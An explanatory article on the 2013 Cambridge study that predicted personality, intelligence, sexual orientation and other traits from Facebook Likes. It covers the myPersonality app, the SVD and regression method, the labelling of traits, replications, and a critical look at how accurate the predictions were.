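# The 2013 study that predicted personality, intelligence and sexual orientation from Facebook Likes, and what followed from it

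## Background: Likes, personality tests and the myPersonality app

In April 2013 the psychologists Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell and the machine-learning researcher Thore Graepel published a four-page paper, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 volunteers in the United States to build statistical models that estimated age, gender, ethnicity, religion, political views, sexual orientation, personality, intelligence and drug use, among other things. A characteristic estimated this way, without the person having disclosed it, is called an inferred trait. The record that a person's online or device activity leaves behind, such as these Likes, is called a digital footprint.

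Kosinski and Stillwell worked at the University of Cambridge's Psychometrics Centre, which specialises in psychological measurement, and Graepel worked at Microsoft Research in the same city. Kosinski, the lead author, had a background in what he called traditional small-sample questionnaire research. According to Morgan (2018), in *Michal Kosinski*, he was the Centre's deputy director before he finished his PhD in 2013. He and Graepel designed the research and analysed the data, which came from an app that Stillwell had been running since 2007.

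### The Like

Facebook added the Like on 9 February 2009. It let users endorse a friend's photo or status update, an advertisement, an outside website or a Facebook page with one click. Almost anything could have a page: a band, a restaurant, a cosmetics brand, a politician, or a shared joke such as "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps". Anyone who Liked a page then received its news. Before 2009, users had typed their favourite activities and interests into free-text boxes. Kosinski, Matz and colleagues (2015) recall in *Facebook as a Research Tool for the Social Sciences* that Facebook later converted those entries into Likes. A long-standing user's list could therefore mix tastes typed in years earlier with things the person had clicked since.

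In 2012 a user's list of Likes was public by default, a setting that Facebook changed soon after the study came out. Browsing histories, search queries and card purchases hold much the same kind of information, since someone who Likes a singer probably also plays the songs, but those records mostly stay with the companies that collect them. Likes don't reflect taste alone, because Facebook's software decides which posts and pages each user sees, and people can only Like what they see.

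### The Big Five and the self-report score

Most research in this field describes personality with the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the last of which some researchers reverse and call emotional stability. Psychologists found these five dimensions by asking large numbers of people to rate someone on a long list of adjectives, then using factor analysis to find groups of ratings that rise and fall together. For example, people who get high ratings for "happy" tend to get high ratings for "cheerful" as well, which suggests that both words reflect one underlying dimension. Each dimension is a continuous scale, and most people are somewhere in the middle.

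The table's descriptions of high and low scorers follow *The Personality of Popular Facebook Users*, a 2012 conference paper by Quercia, Lambiotte and colleagues. The sample statements come from the International Personality Item Pool, a public-domain collection of test items that Stillwell's app drew on.

| Trait | High scorers | Low scorers | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Imaginative | Conventional | "Have a vivid imagination" |
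| Conscientiousness | Organised | Spontaneous | "Am always prepared" |
| Extraversion | Outgoing | Solitary | "Make friends easily" |
| Agreeableness | Trusting | Competitive | "Have a good word for everyone" |
| Neuroticism | Prone to stress and worry | Emotionally stable | "Often feel blue" |

The person taking the test marks how accurately each statement describes them, typically from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Some statements describe the opposite of the trait, such as "Don't talk a lot" for extraversion, and the scoring reverses those answers, so that a 2 becomes a 4. Someone who answers 5, 4 and 3 to three outgoing statements and 2 to the reversed one therefore scores (5 + 4 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 4.0 for extraversion. This average is hard to interpret without knowing how other people score, so the feedback usually compares the person with them. The 2013 study used a version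 with 20 statements, four per trait.

The personality test produces a self-report score, which summarizes what people say about themselves. Quercia and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, write that such scores are stable over time and agree well with how friends see the same person. That is a fair reason to take the scores seriously, but a model trained on them learns to predict questionnaire answers, including whatever people get wrong about themselves or exaggerate to look better.

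### Correlation, reliability and AUC

Correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. If five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on an extraversion test and then 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 a month later, both sets of scores average 3. Multiplying each person's distance from the average on the first test by their distance on the second gives 2, 2, 0, 0 and 4, which add up to 8. If everyone had repeated their first score, the total would have been 10, so the correlation is 8 divided by 10, or 0.8. Its square, 0.64, is the share of the variance in one set of scores that the other explains.

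Because these are the same people taking the same test twice, 0.8 is also the test's test-retest reliability. Real questionnaires fall short of 1 because people misread statements, answer in a different mood or actually change. Short questionnaires are less reliable, since one careless answer in four affects the score far more than one in twenty. In the 2013 study, the test-retest reliability for openness was only 0.50. Kosinski and colleagues' 2015 article gives an average reliability of 0.91 for the app's 100-statement questionnaire. That figure is internal consistency, the degree to which a person's answers to related statements agree within a single sitting, so it can't be used in place of test-retest reliability.

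Correlations between personality and behaviour are usually far below 0.8. Among 172,952 American Facebook users, Quercia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.2 between extraversion and the logarithm of the number of friends, which explains about 4% of the variance. Yet when they sorted the same users into 40 groups by friend count, average extraversion rose across the groups in an almost straight line, and extreme extraverts could expect twice as many friends as extreme introverts. So a weak correlation can describe large groups very well but individuals poorly. Even with a correlation of 0.4, if predicted and actual scores both follow a bell curve, a person whom a model places in the upper half of a trait belongs there about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

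For yes-or-no traits, researchers use the AUC, or "area under the receiver-operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Suppose a model that predicts who smokes gives two smokers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-smokers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The smoker has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a smoker and a non-smoker, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5.

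An AUC of 0.83 means that in 83% of pairs of one smoker and one non-smoker, the model gives the smoker the higher score. It does not mean that the model labels 83% of people correctly. If it calls everyone who scores above 0.5 a smoker, it misses one smoker, wrongly flags one non-smoker, and gets three of the five people right. The wording of the 2013 paper makes this easy to miss, because Kosinski and colleagues write that their model classified people correctly in a given percentage of "cases", by which they mean pairs.

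### The myPersonality app

Stillwell wrote myPersonality in the summer of 2007, between an undergraduate course in psychology and a PhD at the University of Nottingham. He planned to share a personality questionnaire with his 50 Facebook friends, according to *myPersonality Project website* (Stillwell and Kosinski, 2015), though the 2015 article gives the number as 150. The friends passed it on to their own friends, and soon thousands of people a day were taking part. Kosinski, then a graduate student at Cambridge, joined in 2009. By February 2010 the app had collected nearly 4 million responses and had more than 600,000 users a month, according to the abstract of a Cambridge seminar, *MyPersonality* (Stillwell, 2010). When the two closed the app in 2012, saying they lacked the time to maintain it, six million people had taken at least one of its questionnaires.

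The app gave users an instant description of themselves. In Pierian Puddle's *facebook app based on big 5 personality*, a blogger who signs as Mark described how it worked in December 2007. The test started with 10 statements, and users could answer up to 100 for a more reliable result. They could also post their scores on their profiles, compare themselves with friends, look for a "personality twin" among strangers and invite friends to rate them. Mark thought most Facebook apps were a waste of time but liked this one, partly because it used a test that psychologists recognised.

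The friends' ratings helped the app spread, because people who came to rate someone often stayed to take the test. Stillwell and Kosinski later offered 25 tests, including an intelligence test modelled on Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices and a scale of satisfaction with life. The longest had 300 statements and took up to an hour. To take it, users had to fill in marketing surveys or give $4 towards hosting. Stillwell owned the app and earned revenue from it, which he declared in the 2013 paper.

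Nobody paid the participants. The Cambridge Psychometrics Centre argues that this led to honest answers, since feedback was the only reward and a false answer would spoil it. The 2015 article gives some support for this, as the gender that people gave in a questionnaire matched their Facebook profile in 98.8% of 28,628 cases. But gender is easy to report truthfully, so a match is rather weak evidence that people are candid about how organised or kind they are. The sample was also biased, because an app that spreads from friend to friend picks up people with many friends and people who resemble the first users. Kosinski and his co-authors admit this in the same article, but respond that most psychological research relies on undergraduates, and that even an under-represented group such as the over-55s came to nearly 100,000 people.

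Users could take a test without sharing their Facebook data. To donate a profile, they had to read and accept a consent statement and then confirm the choice in a Facebook pop-up window. The donation could cover Likes, status updates and demographic details. Graham Cluley's *Four-million Facebook users’ data wide open for anyone to download for years* quotes the terms, in which the researchers promised to distribute the data so that it "cannot be traced back to the individual user". Stillwell told Gizmodo in 2018 that people could delete their data through the app until 2017.

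Stillwell and Kosinski also say that they never recorded any data about users' friends. This needs a small qualification, because the 2013 paper includes the density of users' friendship networks, meaning how many of a person's friends are friends with one another. Calculating that requires some record of the links between those friends. In its *Statement on politics*, the Cambridge Psychometrics Centre makes the narrower and safer claim that none of its apps ever obtained profile information from users' friends.

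Sources disagree on how many users donated their data. The project website puts the share at about 40%, which would be some 2.4 million people, while the 2015 article gives about 30%, or "over 2 million". Morgan's figure of 4 million Facebook profiles matches neither. Roughly two million is the safest estimate. By 2015, nearly 200 researchers at more than 100 institutions had used the data, and sharing continued until April 2018.

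### What researchers could already predict

Before Facebook existed, psychologists had studied how well observers judge people's personalities from their bedrooms or offices. The move online made such evidence easier to collect. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2007), a team at Microsoft Research Asia, tried to predict the gender and age of web users who had not provided them, because advertisers wanted this information and users were reluctant to give it. For *Demographic Prediction Based on User’s Browsing Behavior*, they took one week of clicks on a large website by 189,480 people whose gender and age they knew, trained a model on half of the people and tested it on the other half.

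They had little data on most people, who had visited only a few pages, so they borrowed information from users with similar habits. To find those users, they compressed the table of users and pages with singular value decomposition, a mathematical tool that Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel later applied to Likes. The model's F1 score, averaged over the groups, was 79.7% for gender and 60.3% for age in five bands. F1 combines precision (the share of the people a model assigns to a group who really belong to it) with recall (the share of the group that the model finds).

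Other researchers, cited in the 2013 paper, had linked personality to the contents of personal websites, to music collections, and to features of Facebook and Twitter profiles such as the number of friends. Some of these studies were small. Jennifer Golbeck and her co-authors, for example, predicted the Big Five from the personal information and posts of 167 Facebook users. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel had also studied the link between personality and the websites people choose, and *Manifestations of user personality in website choice and behaviour* (Kosinski, Bachrach and colleagues, 2013) extended that work to more than a third of a million users later the same year.

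The closest forerunner on sexual orientation was a class project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Two students, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network and found that the share of a man's friends who identified themselves as gay could help predict whether he was gay himself. According to FlowingData, a statistics blog, gay men had on average around seven times as many gay friends as straight men did. The students checked their model against some men they privately knew to be gay, and it identified all of them. That is a weak test, since a model that labelled everyone gay would pass it too. Marcus (2009) reported in *Too much information* that the method did less well for lesbians and for bisexual people. Still, the project raised the worry that Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel would take up four years later, that a man's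 friends list might reveal his orientation even if he never stated it.

Companies were already making similar predictions. In one example from the 2013 paper, a large American retailer used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them relevant offers. Kosinski told Morgan that he was "not the first person who figured it out", and that firms such as Netflix and Facebook were already inferring personality from digital footprints with more sophisticated methods than his. He may well be right, but firms had little reason to publish what they could do.

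The mathematics and the general idea were familiar. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel added breadth, using a single, very simple source. Earlier studies had typically predicted one or two things, or had worked with a few hundred or a few thousand people, or had needed a record that outsiders could not easily get. The 2013 study applied one procedure to one kind of public record to estimate more than a dozen traits. It had data on gender, age and personality from tens of thousands of people, but the samples for the more private traits were much smaller: 1,350 people had taken the intelligence test, 856 had answered the question about drugs, and 766 had said whether their parents stayed together.

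## How the 2013 study turned Likes into predictions

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel put the volunteers' Likes into a very large table and compressed each person's row into 100 numbers. For each trait, they then fitted a formula to estimate it from those numbers, and compared the estimates with answers they already had from questionnaires, surveys and profiles. *Mining Big Data to Extract Patterns and Predict Real-Life Outcomes* (Kosinski, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is a tutorial on building predictive models from large data sets like this one.

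### The table of users and pages

The volunteers had Liked more than nine million different things, most of which had only one or a few fans in the sample. Something with a single fan can't help predict anything about other people, so Kosinski and colleagues removed everything with fewer than 20 fans. They also removed every user with fewer than two Likes. That left the 58,466 volunteers and 55,814 Likes. Some of these Likes were for statements, such as "I hate myself", but they are all called pages here.

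Each user has a row in the table and each page has a column. The cell where they meet contains 1 if the user Liked the page and 0 otherwise. About 10 million of the 3.3 billion cells contain a 1, so 99.7% of the table is zeros. The median user had 68 Likes, and some users with far more raised the average to 170.

The zeros are hard to interpret. Someone without a Like for Bruce Lee may dislike his films, may never have come across the page, or may rarely click on anything. Nearly all the information is in the ones, which are very sparse. If the researchers had tried to estimate a separate weight for every page from the 1,350 people who had taken the intelligence test, they would have had 41 times as many weights as people. Countless sets of weights would have matched those people's scores almost perfectly, but most would have been useless for predicting anybody else's.

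### Singular value decomposition with four users

The researchers used singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds groups of pages that the same people tend to Like. Each such pattern is called a component. The first component accounts for as much of the variation in the table of users and Likes as any single pattern can, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Each user gets a score on each component, and the analyst keeps only the first few components.

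A small example with four users and four pages shows how the method works. Users A and B like pages 1 and 2, C likes pages 3 and 4, and D likes only page 3.

| User | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page 4 | Score on component 1 | Score on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.38 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

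The first component consists of pages 1 and 2, each with a weight of 0.71. The second consists of page 3, with a weight of 0.85, and page 4, with a weight of 0.53. Page 3 has the larger weight because two users Liked it and only one Liked page 4. A user's score on a component is the sum of the weights of the pages they Liked, so user C scores 0.85 + 0.53 = 1.38 on the second component and user D scores 0.85.

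Multiplying a user's score by a page's weight gives an estimate of the original cell. For D and page 4, the estimate is 0.85 × 0.53 = 0.45, although the cell contains 0 because D never Liked page 4. The estimate is above 0 because the only person besides D who Liked page 3 also Liked page 4. These estimates aren't probabilities (the one for C and page 3 is 1.17), but D's estimates still separate page 4 from pages 1 and 2, which both get 0.

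If a fifth user, E, Likes only page 4, D and E have no Like in common, so comparing their rows directly shows no similarity. But their component scores are similar, because E scores 0 on the first component and 0.53 on the second. Whatever a researcher learns about C and D therefore helps to predict E's traits. A table of 99.7% zeros is usable because two people can resemble each other through pages that other people Liked together, even if their lists don't overlap. SVD also needs no information about anyone's traits, so all 58,466 users helped to shape the components, even for a trait that only a few hundred of them had reported.

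Two components preserve about 95% of the variation in the toy table. In the real one, the first 100 components explained only 28%. That matters less than it seems to, because the aim was to predict traits, not to reconstruct anyone's Likes. To choose how many to use, Kosinski and colleagues plotted their prediction accuracy for openness and extraversion against the number of components. Accuracy rose steeply, then flattened early. Adding the third component alone raised the correlation for openness from 0.1 to 0.4, and adding the fifth produced a similar rise for extraversion.

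For sexual orientation, drug use and whether a user's parents had stayed together, the researchers kept only 30 components because they had data on fewer users. Each component adds a weight to estimate, and fewer weights can be estimated reliably from 856 answers about drugs than from 54,373 personality tests.

### From scores to predictions

For a trait measured on a scale, such as age, the researchers used linear regression. The prediction is a starting value plus each component score times its own weight:

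age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

The regression picks the weights that bring the predictions closest to the true ages. In the toy case, suppose the predicted age is 20 plus 10 times the second score. The predictions are then 20 for A and B, about 34 for C and 28.5 for D. D's prediction is lower than C's only because D has Liked fewer pages. With a table of ones and zeros, a user with few Likes gets small scores, which keep the prediction close to the starting value.

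For yes-or-no traits they used logistic regression, which converts the same kind of weighted sum, z, into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z for smoking were the second score minus 1, C would have a 59% chance of being a smoker, D 46% and A 27%.

The components are an intermediate step and can be removed afterwards. In the toy case, adding 10 years per point on the second component is the same as adding 8.5 years for Liking page 3, 5.3 years for Liking page 4 and nothing for pages 1 and 2. *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2015) gives the general formula, which also divides each component's weight by the component's size because the paper's scores are on a different scale. So for any trait, the finished model amounts to a list of 55,814 numbers, one for each page, and a prediction is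 the starting value plus the numbers for the pages a person has Liked. The model can't account for, for example, two Likes that together indicate something neither indicates alone.

A later comparison found no overall benefit from the compression. Clark and Provost (2016), in *Matrix-Factorization-Based Dimensionality Reduction in the Predictive Modeling Process*, pointed out that the 2013 study never compared its models with models that skipped SVD. They did so with a later version of the myPersonality data, which had grown to 211,018 users and 179,605 pages. The models without SVD used logistic regression on the raw Likes, with a penalty on large weights to keep them from relying too heavily on rare pages. With the penalty at its standard setting, SVD made no overall difference on 21 yes-or-no tasks, though it helped with the harder ones and hurt the easier ones. When they tuned the penalty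 and the number of components for each task, SVD lowered the AUC by a median of 0.012.

Clark and Provost found that SVD improved predictions for nine of the ten numeric-scale traits they tried, by a median of 0.048 in the correlation, though they call that part of their work preliminary. They criticize SVD for adding needless complexity, and say they don't doubt the original results. If anything, the 2013 figures for yes-or-no traits were slightly lower than they could have been without SVD.

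### Where the known answers came from

To fit a regression, the researchers needed people whose traits they already knew. They got these known traits, called labels in machine learning, from several sources.

| Trait | Source of the label | Users | Make-up of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Five personality | Questionnaire with 20 statements | 54,373 | |
| Intelligence | Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, cut to 20 items | 1,350 | |
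| Satisfaction with life | Five-item scale | 2,340 | |
| Age | Facebook profile | 52,700 | Average 25.6 |
| Gender | Facebook profile | 57,505 | 62% female |
| Relationship status | Facebook profile | 46,027 | 49% single |
| Religion | Facebook profile, free text | 18,833 | 90% Christian, 10% Muslim |
| Political views | Facebook profile, free text | 9,752 | 65% liberal |
| Sexual orientation | "Interested in" field of the profile | Not stated | 4.3% of men and 2.4% of women homosexual |
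| Number of friends and density of network | Facebook profile | 17,601 | Median of 204 friends |
| Ethnicity | Researchers' judgement of profile photos | 7,000 | 73% Caucasian, 14% African American |
| Cigarettes | Optional survey | 1,211 | 30% smoke |
| Alcohol | Optional survey | 1,196 | 50% drink |
| Drugs | Optional survey | 856 | 21% take drugs |
| Parents together until user was 21 | Optional survey | 766 | 56% together |

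Some of the labels are cruder than their names suggest. Anyone who said they drank "less than once a week" counts as a drinker, and someone who takes drugs once a year likewise counts as a drug user. For religion, the researchers looked for particular entries, such as "Christian", "Catholic" and "Jesus Christ" for Christians and "Muslim", "Islam" and "Sunni" for Muslims. None of the rules they list covers a user who typed "Baptist" or "Shia".

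The researchers judged ethnicity from users' photos, which don't always show the user. In a subsample, however, these labels correlated at r = 0.98 with what users had said about their own background in a survey. Using photos also meant that the labels didn't depend on users choosing to declare their ethnicity.

Kosinski and colleagues describe their political label inconsistently. In the main text it is "Liberal"/"Conservative", with 9,752 users. The abstract refers to Democrats and Republicans, and the supplementary material says that they counted only party entries, such as "Democrat", "GOP" and "Republican Party". The two labels don't cover the same people, because many Americans call themselves conservative without belonging to a party, and someone who types a party's name into a profile is probably more committed than average.

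Clark and Provost, who followed the party rule, found 12,936 such users. That is only a third more than in 2013, in a data set more than three times the size, which might mean that the original 9,752 included people who had written "liberal" or "conservative". This is weak evidence, though, because their count for religion was far below the original, so something else may have changed in the data. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because their model separated the parties about as well as the 2013 one, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.85.

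Other results depended more on the labels. Clark and Provost had no access to the photos, so they took ethnicity from a survey question and got an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.95 in the original study. For drug use, they had 2,711 answers instead of 856 and got an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.65. The original figures for the small survey groups were therefore rather uncertain, and at least one was too low. The replication was not fully independent, because its larger data set came from the same app and had grown out of the earlier one.

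### Testing on people outside the fit

A regression with 100 weights looks more accurate on the people used to fit it than on new people. To measure how well their models predicted new people, the researchers used 10-fold cross-validation. They split the users at random into ten equal groups, fitted the weights on nine and predicted the traits of the tenth, then repeated this until they had predicted every group. Each round used about 49,000 people for fitting and 5,400 for testing when predicting personality, but only 689 and 77 for the question about parents. Every accuracy figure in the study comes from comparing these predictions with the known answers. The figures range from near-perfect separation of some groups to modest correlations for most personality traits.

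The procedure has a small flaw. According to the method diagram in the paper by Kosinski and colleagues, the researchers ran SVD on the whole table before cross-validating the regressions. The Likes of people in the test group therefore helped shape the components, although their traits were kept out of the fit. A company assessing a stranger would not have had that person's Likes when it built its model.

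Clark and Provost's comparison removes most of this worry. Their models on the raw Likes used no components, so nothing could leak, and they predicted yes-or-no traits at least as well as the models that used SVD. For the numeric traits, where SVD did help, a little of its advantage could come from the leak, because Clark and Provost also computed their components from everybody. Any such gain would be small, because removing a tenth of the 58,466 rows would hardly change patterns that thousands of people share. The choice of 100 components raises a similar problem, since the researchers made it by looking at accuracy on the same users whose results they reported. But accuracy had already levelled off by 100 components, so they can't have gained much.

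### How many Likes it takes

Half the users had 68 Likes or fewer. To test how well the method works with few Likes, Kosinski and colleagues took 500 users who had at least 300 Likes each and predicted their gender, age and openness from random subsets of 1 to 300 of those Likes. Even one Like gave a better result than guessing, and each additional Like improved accuracy by less than the one before.

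This experiment shows how much information a Like carries, but it shows less about people who rarely use the button. All 500 people in it were heavy users, and a random 20 Likes from someone with 300 may differ from the only 20 that a cautious person ever gave. The researchers add that about half of the users had at least 100 Likes and about a fifth had at least 250. The first figure doesn't fit a median of 68, so it is probably best treated as a generous rounding.

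Bin Tareaf, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Automatic Personality Prediction Using Facebook Like Categories*, found the same tendency using myPersonality data on more than 700,000 people. They replaced each page with the category Facebook had assigned to it, such as politics or sport. Predictions of personality improved as they raised the minimum number of Likes per person, as long as they kept the number of people in the training data fixed. When they let that number fall, predictions got worse because the higher minimum left fewer people to learn from. A minimum of 250 Likes excluded about 75% of the users.

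### Volunteers, and people who had already told

The volunteers were mostly female, with an average age of 25.6. In slides from a talk, Stillwell (2018) rates their data as higher quality than lab data. Their answers may be better, but a formula fitted to these volunteers might still not work for people who ignored the app, since they may use Facebook less or differently.

The app spread from friend to friend, a method that Kosinski recommended to other researchers as relatively cheap (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2015). This adds a subtler problem, because friends share schools, towns and jokes, and they Like the same pages. When the researchers split users at random, some people in the test group must have had friends in the group used to fit the model, so a page popular in one high school could help predict the age of a pupil there. Predictions would be less accurate for someone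 with no friends in the data. The effect is probably small because the sample was spread across the whole country, but random splitting can't reveal it.

The most serious objection, which Kosinski and colleagues raise themselves in the supplementary material, is that they knew people's politics, religion, relationship status and sexual orientation only if they had put them on their profile. Only about 17% of the sample had a usable label for politics, and 32% for religion. People who declare such things may also Like more revealing pages. Among the strongest signs of a Republican were the pages "George W Bush" and "Positively Republican", and among the strongest signs of a Muslim was "I'm A Muslim & I'm Proud". Someone who deliberately leaves the religion field blank is unlikely to Like that page. The privacy at stake is that of people who don't disclose these traits, and the study did not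 test whether the method could predict the traits for them.

Kosinski and colleagues reply that the model also predicted things users had reported only in private, such as their test scores and drug use. This shows that the method doesn't depend entirely on people who advertise their traits, but we don't know how much less accurate it would be for people who don't. The predictions for smoking, drinking and drugs were weaker than those for party, religion and male homosexuality, as one would expect if disclosure had made the last three easier to predict. But relationship status, which people had also declared, was no easier to predict than smoking, and ethnicity, which the researchers had judged from photos, was the easiest of all. Some traits are more closely tied to what people Like. To separate the two explanations, someone would need to confidentially ask users with blank profiles what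 they would have written there.

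## Personality and intelligence: what the Likes revealed

The religion of people who state it on Facebook may be easy to predict because they aren't trying to hide it. Facebook has no profile field for extraversion or intelligence, so the 2013 models had to predict users' scores on the app's tests, which were more private. Kosinski and colleagues measured the models' accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

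The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.39 for intelligence. It was no higher than 0.30 for the other three personality traits, and lowest for satisfaction with life, at 0.17. For age it was 0.75. Likes also predicted fairly well how many friends a person had (0.47) and how closely those friends were connected (0.52).

All these correlations were statistically significant at p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce them. With 2,340 people completing the life-satisfaction scale, even a correlation of 0.07 would have met that threshold. Kosinski and colleagues' abstract includes happiness among the attributes that Likes can "accurately predict", which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.17. They suggest that the scale picks up passing moods, while Likes build up over a longer period and may only reflect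 long-term happiness. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

### What the correlations mean for one person

The table gives each correlation and its square, which is the share of variance explained. The last column shows how often a prediction would put someone in the correct half of the scale. This is calculated as 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which holds if predicted and actual scores together follow a bell curve. Age in this young sample doesn't follow one, so its figure is only a rough guide.

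| Trait | Correlation | Variance explained | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.75 | 56% | 77% |
| Openness | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 16% | 63% |
| Intelligence | 0.39 | 15% | 63% |
| Conscientiousness, agreeableness, neuroticism | up to 0.30 | up to 9% | up to 60% |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.17 | 3% | 55% |

The average IQ is 100, and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Guessing 100 for every user would typically be off by 15 points. Using their Likes reduces the typical error to 13.8 points. If the model estimates a user's IQ at 106, which is higher than its estimate for about 85% of users, the true score could easily be anywhere from 79 to 133.

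The predictions are more useful for groups than for individuals. The tenth of users with the highest predicted intelligence would have an average IQ of about 110, and roughly three-quarters of them would score above 100. An advertiser could use the predictions to find an audience of above-average intelligence, but an employer using them to judge a single applicant would be wrong far too often.

In a Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Using Computational Psychology to Profile Unhappy and Happy People*, Samson (2018) tested how well predicted Big Five scores work for individuals. He used simulated scores for 10,000 people, survey data from 3.1 million and Twitter data from 1,471 users, and included accuracies higher than current methods could reach. It was usually better to assume that everyone was average than to use the predicted scores. Sorting people into low, medium and high groups didn't help.

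A well-fitted regression should never do worse than assuming that everyone is average, but its predictions can do worse if they are spread further apart. Suppose we measure error as the average squared difference between predicted and real scores, and call the error from assuming that everyone is average 1. A regression keeps its predictions close to the average, and its error is 1 − r², where r is the correlation between predicted and real scores. For openness, that is 0.82. If someone stretches the predictions until they are as spread out as the real scores, the error becomes 2(1 − r), or 1.14 for openness. It stays above 1 until the correlation reaches 0.5. Dividing people into three equal groups has much the same effect, because it puts a third of them in the "high" group even if their predicted scores were close to the average.

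Aleksandr Kogan supervised Samson for most of the PhD. Kogan had collected Facebook data for Cambridge Analytica and so had a stake in the answer, but the arithmetic is still correct.

A correlation of 0.43 is still respectable by the standards of personality research. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, report that people's ratings of their own personality correlate with observers' ratings at 0.29 to 0.41.

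### Likes against the openness test

Kosinski and colleagues make a bolder claim about openness, concluding that a user's Likes are "roughly as informative" as the test score itself. The 20-statement test had a test-retest reliability of only 0.50 for openness, not much above the model's 0.43. The University of Cambridge repeated the claim in its press release but left out the test's reliability and length.

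The consultancy b.telligent objected in a blog post about Cambridge Analytica that such a short questionnaire is the lowest possible standard of comparison. It argued that full personality tests have 100 statements or more and are far more accurate than predictions from Likes. The post puts the accuracy of the openness prediction at 78% of the questionnaire's reliability, but the paper's figures, 0.43 for the prediction and 0.50 for the questionnaire, give 86%.

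The objection is right about the comparison, but an unreliable test also limits how well Likes can correlate with its scores, because no model can predict the random part of someone's answers. Psychologists usually treat a test score as the person's underlying trait plus random error, and reliability is the share of variance in the scores that comes from the trait. With a reliability of 0.50, the score correlates with underlying openness at √0.50, or 0.71. The model's predictions correlate with the score at 0.43, so their correlation with underlying openness should be 0.43 / 0.71, or 0.61. After squaring, the test explains 50% of the variance in underlying openness and Likes explain 37%, so "roughly as informative" is a generous description but not an absurd one.

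A four-statement test measures openness imprecisely, with a reliability of only 0.50. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of a test that is k times as long: kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the reliability of the original. Using five times as many openness statements, as in the app's 100-statement test, would raise the reliability to 0.83 if the added statements were equally good. A test with two statements would explain 33% of the variance in underlying openness, and one with three would explain 43%. A user's entire list of Likes explained 37%, so it was more informative than two questionnaire statements but less informative than three.

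Likes revealed less about extraversion than a single statement on the personality test did. Kosinski and colleagues write that their accuracy for the remaining traits was about half the test's reliability, which implies a reliability of about 0.8 for extraversion. By the same calculation, Likes explain about 20% of the variance in underlying extraversion, while a single statement explains about 50%. Likes reveal more about openness than about extraversion, but they nearly matched the openness test mainly because that test was so poor.

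These calculations assume that 0.50 is a fair estimate, but the paper's main text doesn't give the number of people who took the test twice or how long they waited. If they waited a year, some people's personalities may have changed. The test would then have been more accurate on the day than 0.50 suggests, and the gap between it and Likes would be wider. People who retake a personality test on Facebook may also be unusual, for example because they disliked their first result.

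A short test can be more reliable than this. *The mini-IPIP scales* (2006) describes a different 20-statement questionnaire, also with four statements per trait, whose retest correlations over weeks and months were close to those of the 50-statement test it came from. The Cambridge team used the app's 100-statement questionnaire in its later study, Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell (2015), *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*.

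Likes may also predict openness well for the simpler reason that the questionnaire measures it partly through things people can Like. *Assessment of individual differences in online social networks using machine learning* (Idani, 2017), another Cambridge thesis on the app's data, lists openness statements from the full questionnaire about believing in the importance of art, disliking poetry, enjoying going to art museums and tending to vote for liberal candidates. A person who Likes a museum, a poet and a Democratic senator has more or less responded to these statements already, whereas nothing on Facebook corresponds so directly to "Am always prepared".

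Idani also found that open people were the easiest to predict and neurotic people the hardest. That fits earlier research the thesis cites, in which open people shared more about themselves online and neurotic people presented a more idealised picture of themselves. Idani agreed that existing predictions fell short of long questionnaires, but reported a new model, built from decision trees, that matched the questionnaires.

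### Curly Fries

The finding most people remember is that liking "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence. Kosinski and colleagues also listed "Thunderstorms", "The Colbert Report" and "Science" among the best predictors. The best predictors of low intelligence included the cosmetics chain Sephora, "I Love Being A Mom", Harley Davidson and the country band Lady Antebellum. Stillwell (2018), in *Predicting Psychology from Social Data*, gives a different selection for high intelligence, which includes *The Godfather*, Mozart and *To Kill a Mockingbird* but not Curly Fries.

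Some Likes have an obvious connection to personality. *You Are What You Like* (2013), an article in the magazine Reason, lists "Beerpong" as a sign of extraversion and "Programming" as a sign of introversion. In Stillwell's slides, fans of "I Hate Everyone" and "I Hate Police" score low on agreeableness. Curly fries have no obvious connection to reasoning ability, so people wanted an explanation for that link.

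The computer scientist Jennifer Golbeck, whose study of 167 Facebook users preceded the 2013 paper, suggested in a talk later that year why liking a page could predict intelligence even when the page's subject was unrelated to it. She began with homophily, the tendency of people to befriend others like themselves, and added that Likes spread through friendship networks much as diseases do. Perhaps a clever person created the page or was among the first to Like it. Friends saw the Like, and because clever people tend to have clever friends, many of those who copied it were clever too. After several rounds, the page had an unusually intelligent following.

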